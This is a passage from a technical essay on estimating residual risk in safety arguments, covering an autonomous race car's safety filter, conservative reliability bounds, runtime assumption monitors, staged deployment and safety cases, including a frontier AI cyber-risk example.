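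Sahin and colleagues tested the real car with assumed frictions of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00, and it stayed in the corridor every time. In simulation at the same true friction, the first failures came at assumed frictions of 0.72 and 1.12, which they did not try on the car. The hardware tests therefore support the simulated result that assumed frictions from 0.80 to 1.00 are harmless, but they don't show at what values the real car would start to fail.

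### Why a pessimistic assumption can also fail

Assuming low grip is safe in the simplified sideways example because the control chooses the sideways acceleration directly, so a car with more grip than expected can just use less of it. A real filter chooses steering and drive commands, and friction changes what those commands do, so assuming low grip may not be safe.

At the limit of grip, a car accelerates sideways at about 7.1 metres per second squared if the friction coefficient is 0.72, and at about 9.0 if it is 0.92. If a filter assumes 0.72 when the true value is 0.92, its prediction of the car's sideways position would be off by about a metre after one second of such cornering, unless it corrected itself along the way. The car turns more sharply than predicted, which can carry it towards the opposite line. A pessimistic filter also acts on its wrong predictions more often. In the simulations,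 the filter intervened in 92% of time steps at the most pessimistic setting and 60% at the most optimistic. Sahin and colleagues attribute the departures to these overcautious commands.

A value function trained only for a friction of 0.92 had the same problem. It allowed departures in every trial at frictions of 0.4 and 0.6, as expected, but also in a third of trials at 1.2 and more than half at 1.6 and 2.0, where the car had more grip than the function was trained for.

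A proof for low friction doesn't cover high friction, so an engineer who is unsure of the friction needs a proof that covers a range. Sahin and colleagues tested a version of the filter that takes the lowest value over a band of 10% either side of the assumed friction. It had no departures, but the band was always centred on the true friction, so the test doesn't show how well the filter works when the assumed friction is wrong. The method also has a theoretical gap, because it checks that some command keeps the car safe at each friction in the band, but not that a single command does so at all of them.

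Assuming low friction is less risky when the same program also chooses the speed, because a planner that expects little grip drives slowly and so needs little. A filter, by contrast, has to correct a driver who may keep driving fast. In *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026), a controller that assumed high friction crashed on a low-grip stretch, while one that assumed a friction coefficient of 0.3 just stayed cautious after the grip improved.

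### Why tiny risk estimates need a second number

If its assumptions hold, the car's guarantee puts the chance of harm at zero, so all the risk comes from cases where they fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that much the same is true of any very small risk estimate. Let $X$ be a catastrophe and $A$ the claim that the argument about it is sound. A report that calculates the risk gives only $P(X \mid A)$, while the actual risk is

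$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose the reported risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Making the calculation more precise would not help, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

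Ord and colleagues think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11% of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. These rates are only a rough guide to how often safety arguments are flawed, because many of the statistical errors were rounding or copying slips, which need not change a conclusion, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

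Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis put the chance that the collider at Brookhaven would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that it is flawed. It was in fact flawed, because it relied on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth, and nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion per year, so this flaw had not hidden a danger.

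*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability of harm from the Large Hadron Collider below $10^{-40}$. Any realistic doubt about the underlying physics makes the exact exponent irrelevant.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an unsound argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but if the estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also respond to the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Finally, they apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the 10% chance that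 they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

The key quantity is $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so this number may be very small, but it needs its own justification. Ord and colleagues calculate how small it would have to be for the collider. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from an event that would kill 6.5 billion people, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given a flaw could not exceed about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had yet supported so low a figure. A physicist who found the disaster far-fetched before reading any safety report might well accept it, and the disagreement would then be about that prior judgement rather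 than the report.

Independent arguments also reduce the second term. The later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would evaporate, that any stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge and so could not be the dangerous kind, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The last argument is needed only if the first two are wrong.

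Bloomfield and Rushby give the same formula for safety cases:

$$R = P_{\text{ok}}\,R_{\text{ok}} + (1 - P_{\text{ok}})\,R_{\neg\text{ok}},$$

where $P_{\text{ok}}$ is confidence in the argument and $R_{\text{ok}}$ is the risk if it is correct. For the car, $P_{\text{ok}}$ is 0.885 if no two assumptions fail together, $R_{\text{ok}}$ is zero, and an average harm chance of 0.283 gives 0.0325 again.

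They describe $R_{\neg\text{ok}}$ as the risk "absent this argument", but that risk can be too low. Suppose the assumptions are false for one car in ten, and 30% of those cars crash while none of the others do. Someone who has seen no argument would put the risk for a random car at 3%. The correct value in the formula is 30%, because $R_{\neg\text{ok}}$ applies only to cars whose assumptions have failed.

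### The worst case

Sometimes nobody can estimate the chance of harm if the argument is wrong. Bishop and colleagues derive a limit that doesn't require it. An expert has confidence $1-x$ that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most $y$, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic reading puts the failure probability at exactly $y$ if the claim is true, and at 1 if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

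$$y(1-x) + x = x + y - xy.$$

The doubt $x$ and the claimed probability $y$ have equal weight in this formula, so a strong claim cannot make up for weak confidence. Bishop and colleagues noticed a related kind of reasoning during the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Experts could not agree that the software of its main protection system failed on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that they were fairly confident of this figure, so they could safely treat a weaker one, 1 in 1,000, as certain. Under the formula, an expert must be 99.91% sure of 1 in 10,000 to support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

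The problem is far worse for claims of one in a billion. Regulators require certain flight-critical electronics to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour. The table treats an hour as one demand and compares the worst case with Ord and colleagues' milder assumption about what happens if the claim is wrong.

| Doubt in the one-in-a-billion claim | Failure certain if the claim is wrong | Failure 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong |
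|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

If we are 99% confident that the assumptions hold, the worst-case chance of harm is about 1%, which is ten million times the claimed one in a billion. Almost nobody can justify a doubt as small as one in a million about a complex system, so in practice the worst case almost never comes close to the claimed figure.

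### When the worst case is too harsh

A system that always fails would fail its first test, so even a short record without failures rules out the worst case. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005. Before any tests, the upper limit on the chance of failure is 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, it drops to 0.00057. The worst remaining case is a failure probability of about 1 in 50, which is high enough to matter but could still produce 50 successes by luck. This is one reason to start with a small deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such policies for autonomous vehicles, which limit early exposure while safe operation strengthens the predictions.

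More failure-free demands lower the limit towards 0.0005 but never below it, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system being perfect or says more about how low the failure probability might be.

The limit also applies to only one demand, and Bishop and colleagues warn against reusing it for many. For the same expert before any tests, treating 0.0105 as an independent chance of failure on each of 100 future demands gives a 65% chance of at least one failure. The worst case consistent with the expert's beliefs is 5.8%, which comes from a 1% chance that the system always fails and a 99% chance that it fails 1 time in 2,000. The figure is lower because the same doubt about the claim applies to every demand, so it counts once rather than 100 times.

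Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of future demands and show how many more tests a conservative assessment requires. They ask how many tests an assessor needs to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will succeed. With a uniform prior, the assessor needs 4,602 tests without a failure. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, and assume the worst within each range. This raises the number to 46,861. If one test fails, the totals are 9,229 with the full prior and 52,320 with the conservative approach.

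If the assessor states probabilities for only two ranges, a single failure can reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, however many tests succeed. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result shows how little the assessor's stated beliefs can support, and they reject the complaint that it is too conservative. Their remedy is to find evidence for more detailed beliefs.

For the car, the worst case sets every chance of harm to 1, which raises the estimate from 0.0325 to the full doubt of 0.115. This is too pessimistic when the team has measured a failure's effects, as with a friction error of 0.10, or when a wide empty strip surrounds the corridor. It is more accurate when a driver is looking for the filter's mistakes and will return to any spot where it reacts too late.

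## Checking assumptions during operation and updating the estimate

The doubts in the worked example are based on evidence from before the deployment, but every session adds new evidence. Software can check some assumptions while the car is moving, and as sessions with no detected violations accumulate, they can lower the doubt about later sessions.

### Monitors for single assumptions

Ruchkin and colleagues split a guarantee into named assumptions so that a program could watch each one. Their framework, CoCo, has three steps.

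1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions. They divide the possible starting states and model settings into small boxes and run a verifier on each. Together, the boxes that pass form a sufficient condition for safety, though the system may also be safe in boxes that fail. The logical formula over simpler assumptions has to imply this condition.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption. A monitor is a program that reads the measurements so far and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that the assumption holds. Engineers adjust its outputs on recorded runs where they know the truth.
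3. Compose the outputs into one confidence in the guarantee, for example by multiplying them.

The second step aims at calibration. When a calibrated monitor outputs 0.8, the assumption holds 80% of the time. For a monitor with output $M$ and an assumption $A$, the expected calibration error is the average gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = E\big[\,|P(A \mid M) - M|\,\big].$$

The conservative calibration error counts only overconfidence, and takes the worst case:

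$$\mathrm{CCE} = \max_{p}\,\big[\,p - P(A \mid M = p)\,\big].$$

Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The assumption holds in 85% of cases when the output is 0.9 and in 70% when it is 0.6. The expected error is 0.075. The conservative error is 0.05, because the monitor is overconfident only when it outputs 0.9. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in either direction, is 0.10.

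Because the assumptions imply safety, a composed monitor that never overstates the chance that they hold also never overstates the chance of safety, but its estimate can be much too low. For example, the strict form of the model-class assumption $A_1$ was probably false throughout Sahin and colleagues' track tests, so an accurate monitor for it would have raised the alarm even though every session ended safely.

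### What the product of two monitors guarantees

Suppose two monitors have maximum calibration errors of at most $e_1$ and $e_2$, and their outputs multiply to $x$. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \mid M_1M_2 = x) \;\ge\; \max(0,\,x-e_1)\times\max(0,\,x-e_2).$$

Neither monitor's output can exceed 1, so each is at least their product $x$. Each assumption therefore holds with probability at least $x$ minus its monitor's error, and independence lets us multiply these two bounds. With $x = 0.9$ and errors of 0.05, both assumptions hold with probability at least $0.85 \times 0.85$, or about 0.72. With the same errors, a composed output of 0.3 guarantees a probability of only about 0.06, which is why Ruchkin and colleagues warn against treating low outputs as conservative. They prove the bound for two assumptions, but the car has five.

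The proof needs two independence conditions:

- Among moments with the same composed output, the two assumptions hold or fail independently.
- Once a monitor's own output is known, the composed output adds no information about that monitor's assumption.

(A separate bound on the expected error also requires that fixing the composed output does not make the individual outputs more variable. Ruchkin and colleagues found this hard to prove, but it held in all their experiments.)

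Shared causes of failure make both conditions doubtful. Ruchkin and colleagues write that the first is conservative unless the assumptions have such a cause. The damp-track example suggests the reverse, since the shared cause there made it slightly more likely that both assumptions held. The second condition is more worrying because, in the same example, the grip assumption fails in 2.5% of all sessions but in about 30% of those where the state estimate has failed. An alarm from the state-estimate monitor is therefore strong evidence about grip, but the grip monitor's output may not reflect it.

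Summing the doubts does not require the first condition, and at high confidence it gives a better bound. If two monitors' outputs multiply to 0.9, they add up to at least 1.897, so their doubts add up to at most 0.103. Allowing 0.05 for each monitor's error raises the total doubt to 0.203, which leaves a confidence of about 0.80. The product bound is lower because it treats both outputs as 0.9, but two outputs of 0.9 would multiply to only 0.81.

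### Two simulated case studies

The first study uses a simulated car too weak to climb a hill without first gaining speed on the opposite slope. It counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. The guarantee assumes that the starting position and sensor noise fall within certain combinations, and that the car moves as it would on the gentler of two hills. Ruchkin and colleagues chose the hill at random in each of 2,002 runs. The first monitor keeps a sample of possible starting positions and noise settings, and weights each by how well it fits the measurements. The second checks whether the last six measurements are consistent with the model.

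In the second study, an underwater vehicle approaches a pipeline and has to turn sharply to follow it. It counts as safe at a given moment if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimates whether the vehicle's position and heading are among those that passed verification, and the other checks its motion against the model. The study used 194 runs in a detailed simulator. In a third of them, on average, a fin sticks and limits how fast the vehicle can turn.

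The table shows how well each confidence predicted safety, averaged over 20 random splits of the data into tuning and test halves. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen safe moment receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Confidence | Hill car: area | Hill car: conservative error | Vehicle: area | Vehicle: conservative error |
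|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Second monitor | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The product did better than either monitor alone in both studies. On the underwater vehicle, the gain over the better monitor was only 0.02. The 3,880 test and tuning moments there came from 194 runs, so they are far from independent. Logistic regression, which fits a curve to both outputs, was less overconfident than the product, but it needs recordings in which both monitors ran together. Separate teams can develop their monitors independently if they use the product, because it doesn't need those recordings.

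The product was still overconfident by up to 18 percentage points, and the single monitors had much larger errors than the 0.05 used in the calculation above. On the hill car, their maximum errors for their own assumptions were about 0.16 and 0.32. With those errors, a composed output of 0.9 guarantees a probability of only 0.43.

Ruchkin and colleagues then retuned the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. This removed the product's overconfidence on the underwater vehicle but nearly tripled its expected error, from 0.11 to 0.31. It hardly helped on the hill car, because the second monitor became more overconfident when its output was above 0.9. They suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final judgment about safety.

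### What monitors miss

On the track car, a monitor could compare the measured yaw acceleration with the model's prediction, or check whether satellite and inertial readings agree. Monitors like these can't test whether the specification is adequate, because they can all read normal when a wheel crosses the line while the centre of gravity stays inside the corridor. There is also no monitor for an assumption that nobody listed.

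Monitors also share sensors with the system they check, so a monitor that uses the car's own position estimate cannot detect a misplaced antenna. Several monitors can fail together for the same reason. In their position paper on the underwater vehicle, Ruchkin and colleagues note that one blurry sonar image can cause a missed obstacle, a false detection and a wrong distance. They therefore propose one joint model for all the assumptions about a component.

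A monitor is hard to evaluate once it can intervene. If the filter steers the car away from the line and the car stays in the corridor, the safe outcome doesn't show that the intervention was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* explains that an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, using a model that may itself be wrong. The log should also distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, because a log that counts errors without separating the two can lead even a cautious assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

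Some failures are too rare to monitor by counting. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat propose comparing each critical component's observed failure rate with the rate its designers assumed, and reopening the relevant part of the safety case if the observed rate exceeds a limit. In one of their examples, the assumed rate for a control system is $4 \times 10^{-13}$ and the limit is $3.41 \times 10^{-12}$. If these are rates per hour, a system exactly at the limit fails on average once in about 290 billion hours. A thousand vehicles running continuously would need about 33,000 years to accumulate that many hours, so the comparison is useful only for components that fail far more often.

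### An alarm needs a fallback that still works

In the sideways example, a car drifting at 2 metres per second needs 1 metre to stop if the true push is 2 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 1. If the monitor needs 0.3 seconds of measurements to detect the stronger push, the car drifts 0.6 metres before the alarm. The alarm comes in time only if the stronger push begins at least 1.6 metres from the line.

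The fallback must also not depend on the assumption that has just failed. An emergency manoeuvre that requires dry grip does not help on a damp track. A suitable fallback also depends on the machine. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store and halts where it is if radiation exceeds a limit. Unlike a slow robot, which can stop almost anywhere, a car at the limit of its grip cannot rely on halting where it is.

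A monitor with a fallback lowers the chance that a failed assumption leads to harm. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of the harmful breaches of the disturbance bound in time, and the fallback then works 90% of the time. The chance of harm after a breach falls from 0.3 to 0.084, and the total for the five assumptions falls from 0.0325 to about 0.026. The specification and the gaps in the lists together still contribute 0.06, which no monitor reduces.

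False alarms limit what an operator can do with a monitor's result. In the worked example, the disturbance bound fails in about 3 sessions in 10,000. If its monitor also raises a false alarm in 1 session in 100, about 97% of its alarms are false, and operators may start to ignore them.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose connecting monitors to the safety case. Each monitored claim would have a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, and would be reopened for review if its confidence dropped below that. They have built software that updates the argument when verification results change, but the runtime part is still a proposal. *CUBICS* (2026) and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) both use subjective logic to update confidence during operation.

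### Conservative Bayesian inference

A clean record on its own justifies little confidence about the future. With the uniform prior used earlier, the chance of another $n$ clean hours after the first $n$ is only about 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that at that rate, showing that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years of testing. Assessors can do better because they have reasons for confidence before testing starts, but few can justify a complete prior distribution over failure rates.

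Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of a prior. The assessor states the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation finds the lowest confidence consistent with them. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, need just one number, the probability $p_0$ that a system has no faults and so can never fail. They show that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate $q$. For an assumption about the car, after $n$ clean sessions,

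$$P(\text{next } m \text{ clean}) \;\ge\; \min_{q}\; \frac{p_0 + (1-p_0)(1-q)^{n+m}}{p_0 + (1-p_0)(1-q)^{n}}.$$

The worst $q$ is intermediate, because a large $q$ would already have caused a failure and a tiny one would hardly matter in the next $m$ sessions. For $n = 300$, $m = 100$ and $p_0 = 0.5$, the worst $q$ is about 1 in 270. The formula gives these results for the next 100 sessions after 300 clean ones.

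| Prior confidence that the assumption can never fail | Lowest confidence in the next 100 sessions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 99% |

The first row starts from the same 10% belief that the disturbance bound can never fail, which gave 99.3% earlier when the other 90% was spread evenly over all failure rates. Most of that earlier confidence came from the even spread, which nobody had justified. To reach the 97% that the worked example uses for the bound, an assessor with 300 clean sessions must start out about 76% sure that it can never fail. With a uniform prior and no such belief, reaching 97% took about 3,230 sessions.

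A prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another, as Salako and Muhammad point out. Under the prior with $q$ at 1 in 270, 300 clean sessions raise the probability that the assumption can never fail from 50% to 75%. That 75% is not conservative. If the prior used a much smaller failure rate instead, the clean sessions would be only weak evidence against it, and the probability would stay near 50%.

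Estimating $p_0$ requires separate evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using the record of similar products by the same organisation, or the known share of faults that a verification method catches. Neither gives certainty, and careful development can still go badly wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

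For an assumption such as the disturbance bound, it may be too strong to claim that it can never fail. The assessor can instead assign 50% probability to the claim that it fails in at most 1 session in 100,000, which lowers the 92% by only about 0.1 percentage points. As in the earlier worst-case calculation, a longer record without failures never brings the estimated failure rate below 1 in 100,000.

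### Deploying in stages

Bishop and colleagues use the same formula to decide how fast a fleet of autonomous vehicles can grow. They calculate a confidence horizon, the amount of future operation for which confidence in avoiding an accident stays above a required level. This horizon is a multiple $k$ of the past accident-free operation, and $k$ depends on the prior confidence. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the horizon in calendar time is only $\sqrt{k+1}-1$ times the period already completed. These are their figures for a required confidence of 95%.

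| Prior confidence that the system can never fail | Horizon, constant fleet | Horizon, steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2 × past | 0.1 × past |
| 0.82 | 1 × past | 0.4 × past |
| 0.92 | 5 × past | 1.45 × past |
| 0.93 | 10 × past | 2.3 × past |

In one example with a prior confidence of 0.92, five vehicles run for two years, and then a factory adds ten a month. The horizon drops to 10 months when production starts. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year, then after production begins the horizon stays at about 15 months or more.

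For the car, an assessor who starts 92% sure that the guarantee's assumptions can never fail needs 20 clean sessions to be 95% sure of the next 100. Those sessions add only three percentage points, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. During the first 20 sessions, the team has only the prior to rely on, so it should run them with plenty of empty space around the corridor. The 5% risk applies again at each later stage, but if the 92% is right, the total chance of a failure across all stages is at most 8%.

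A single failure invalidates this argument because it proves that the assumption can fail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts from a weaker belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and also covers records with a few failures.

### When the system or its surroundings change

All these formulas require the future to resemble the past. Bishop and colleagues warn that summer driving does not support predictions about winter, and that driving before a change to the vehicle does not support predictions about driving after it unless there is good evidence that the change made nothing worse.

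*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of an old record still counts as evidence after such a change. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that has driven in a city through a winter and will now drive there in summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the vehicle fails in fewer than 1 scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. The claim is that the vehicle fails in fewer than 1 summer scenario in 1,000.

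After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the guaranteed confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, the same increase as roughly 120 more clean summer scenarios would give. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

The method applies only when there is good reason to believe that new conditions are at least as favourable as those already recorded. Sahin and colleagues' sessions took place on warm, dry days, and nobody has grounds for 90% confidence that the tyres grip at least as well on a morning at 5 °C. The team would have to start a new record for the cold sessions.

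Keeping a separate record for each assumption limits how much evidence a change invalidates. Moving the antenna resets the record for the state estimate but not the one for the vehicle model. New tyres affect the vehicle model and the disturbance bound. Retraining the value function mainly resets the evidence about the numerics, although the new filter may also take the car into states that the old sessions never reached.

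*CUBICS* divides the record by driving situation instead and keeps a separate failure probability for each. This stops easy driving from hiding failures in hard conditions, but leaves less evidence for each situation. If the team divides 300 clean sessions equally among six situations, each has 50. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next 100 sessions in a given situation are all clean is 34%, compared with 75% for the undivided record.

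## Using the result in a safety case for AI

A safety case shows which conclusions depend on each assumption. A reviewer who distrusts the satellite positioning, for example, can trace what relies on it. Without this information, an operator has little use for estimates of single assumptions. Writing the argument down in full also makes its gaps easier to find. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how AI developers can base deployment decisions on safety cases and how regulators can use them to check compliance.

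### The car's safety case

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, each step of the argument supports a parent claim with one or more subclaims, and a sideclaim states the conditions under which the step is valid. The argument for the car needs three steps.

1. The theorem and the computed value function support the claim that the car's centre of gravity stays inside the corridor in all 100 sessions. The sideclaims are the assumptions about the model class, the disturbance bound, the state estimate and the numerics ($A_1$ to $A_4$).
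2. Staying inside the corridor supports the claim that no harm on the operator's list happens. The sideclaim is the specification assumption $A_5$.
3. The absence of listed harms supports the top claim, that the car hurts nobody and damages nothing during 100 dry sessions on this skidpad. The sideclaim is the completeness assumption $A_6$.

The proof covers only the first step. Logically, a sideclaim is another claim that must be true, so the six doubts still add up to 0.165. Bloomfield and Rushby list sideclaims separately because most of the remaining doubt is often about conditions such as model fidelity and completeness.

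For each sideclaim, the table gives evidence a team could offer, a defeater (a specific reason the sideclaim might be wrong) and a possible response.

| Sideclaim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$, model class | Measured residuals, motor tests | Measured accelerations differ from the model by more than the tolerance | Improve the tyre model and recompute the value function |
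| $A_2$, disturbance bound | Largest residual in each of 300 sessions | Every session took place on a warm day | Restrict the top claim to warm days |
| $A_3$, state estimate | Comparison with trackside cameras | The cameras may be misaligned | Survey their positions again |
| $A_4$, numerics | 19,900 clean simulated sessions | The car's computer runs a compressed network | Repeat the sessions with the compressed network |
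| $A_5$, specification | Corner geometry, rollover calculation | Worn tyres may burst | Inspect the tyres before each session |
| $A_6$, completeness | Lists from two separate teams | Both teams have the same training | Add a driver and a mechanic |

While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. One open question about the cameras therefore leaves the top claim unsupported, however high the calculated confidence is. If the team confirms the defeater, it has to change the argument or the car. The claim may still be true, because the position estimate may be accurate even if the cameras are misaligned.

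Some doubts will remain, such as whether inspections have missed a tyre defect. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a residual doubt only if its risk is below a set threshold, and they also consider the number of such doubts. Ten minor warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable where a hundred would not. If a missed tyre defect has a probability of 0.01 and a 20% chance of causing harm, it adds 0.002 to the chance of harm. Ten doubts of that size would add 0.02, more than half the total for the five original assumptions.

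### What the evidence measured and what it means

A safety case uses evidence in two steps. The first step supports a claim about something measured, such as "the largest residual in 300 sessions was 0.52". The second turns this into a claim useful to the argument, such as "the residual will stay below 0.6 in the next 100 sessions".

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap between the two with a problem from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force examined damaged planes that had returned from combat and counted 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. Because all these planes had survived, the holes showed where a plane could take damage and still fly home, not where it most needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the areas with fewer holes, such as the engines. The car's records would be incomplete in a similar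 way if the team kept no logs of sessions that a driver had abandoned.

An assessor can also be confident in a claim without having good evidence for it, because the confidence may have been there from the start. One way to measure what the evidence contributes compares how likely it is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false:

$$\log_{10} \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)},$$

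where $C$ is the claim and $E$ the evidence. Suppose the claim is that the disturbance bound never fails, and the evidence is 300 clean sessions. If the alternative is a bound that fails in 1 session in 100, a clean record has a probability of only 0.05, so the ratio is about 20 and its logarithm 1.3. If the alternative is a bound that fails in 1 session in 1,000, the probability is 0.74 and the logarithm only 0.13. The same record is good evidence against a badly wrong bound and almost none against a slightly wrong one.

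### Why soundness comes before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises and the reviewers accept those premises. One reason is that deleting part of an argument raises the calculated confidence. If the team drops the specification assumption from the car's case, the total doubt falls from 0.165 to 0.115, though the car is no safer. The team can't tell from the calculation that a required assumption is missing, but a reviewer who asks whether staying in the corridor rules out every listed harm will notice.

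Checking soundness first also avoids the problem Bloomfield and Rushby saw in Dempster-Shafer methods, which use one number to measure both soundness and strength. But as Barrett and colleagues point out, Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how strong evidence must be before a reviewer may treat a claim as true, so reviewers have to make that difficult judgement themselves. One reviewer might accept the state-estimate assumption at 90% confidence and another only at 99%. Reviewers should therefore agree on a threshold before they see the evidence.

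### A probability inside the claim

The car's top claim is that no harm happens in 100 sessions, and it contains no probability. By the harm formula, the chance that this claim is false is at most 0.0825, so confidence in it is at least 0.9175. The team could instead claim that the car causes harm in at most 1 session in 1,000. This claim includes a rate, so the team has to give evidence for the rate as well as state its confidence in the claim.

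About five-sixths of the 0.0825 comes from standing assumptions and gaps in the lists. Most likely these problems don't exist and the car is safe in every session, but if they do exist, they may make many sessions dangerous. Dividing 0.0825 by 100 gives an average of about 8 in 10,000 per session, which is not the actual rate in either case.

A developer can choose between a strong claim with lower confidence and a weaker claim with higher confidence. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that an AI system "poses no cyber risk" with a claim that the probability of losses above a stated amount is at most a stated percentage. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the second form when a decision depends on a rate, because the argument then has to justify the rate explicitly.

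### A frontier AI case with seven components

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an argument that deploying a frontier AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They started from a template by Goemans and colleagues for an inability argument, which is meant to show that a system cannot cause a certain harm. One branch deals with novel kinds of cyberattack. Developers cannot test a system for attacks that nobody has thought of, so this branch relies on monitoring after deployment. Its claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline.

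The claim has three subclaims, each with evidence and a sideclaim. For example, the evidence for the third subclaim is a successful test of the emergency shutdown, and the sideclaim is that the test was realistic. Barrett and colleagues invented the confidence figures for illustration. The sideclaim figures here follow from the combined figures that Bloomfield and Rushby quote.

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Combined |
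|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within 5 days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The seventh component is a sideclaim that the three activities follow one another without delay. The six doubts in the table already add up to 1.3, so the lower bound on confidence from summing doubts is 0. Multiplying the six confidences gives 0.22, and Barrett and colleagues report about 0.2 for the whole fragment.

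They then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence. If all seven components have the same confidence $p$, each needs about 99.3%. Adding the doubts gives $7(1-p) = 0.05$, so $p = 0.9929$, while multiplying the confidences gives $p^7 = 0.95$, so $p = 0.9927$.

That is very hard to justify. By the earlier standard for expert judgements, it would take a record of about 420 such statements, all true. The seven components are also only a small part of the full case. With 100 required components, the same target allows an average doubt of 0.0005 for each.

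### A correction to the sum of doubts

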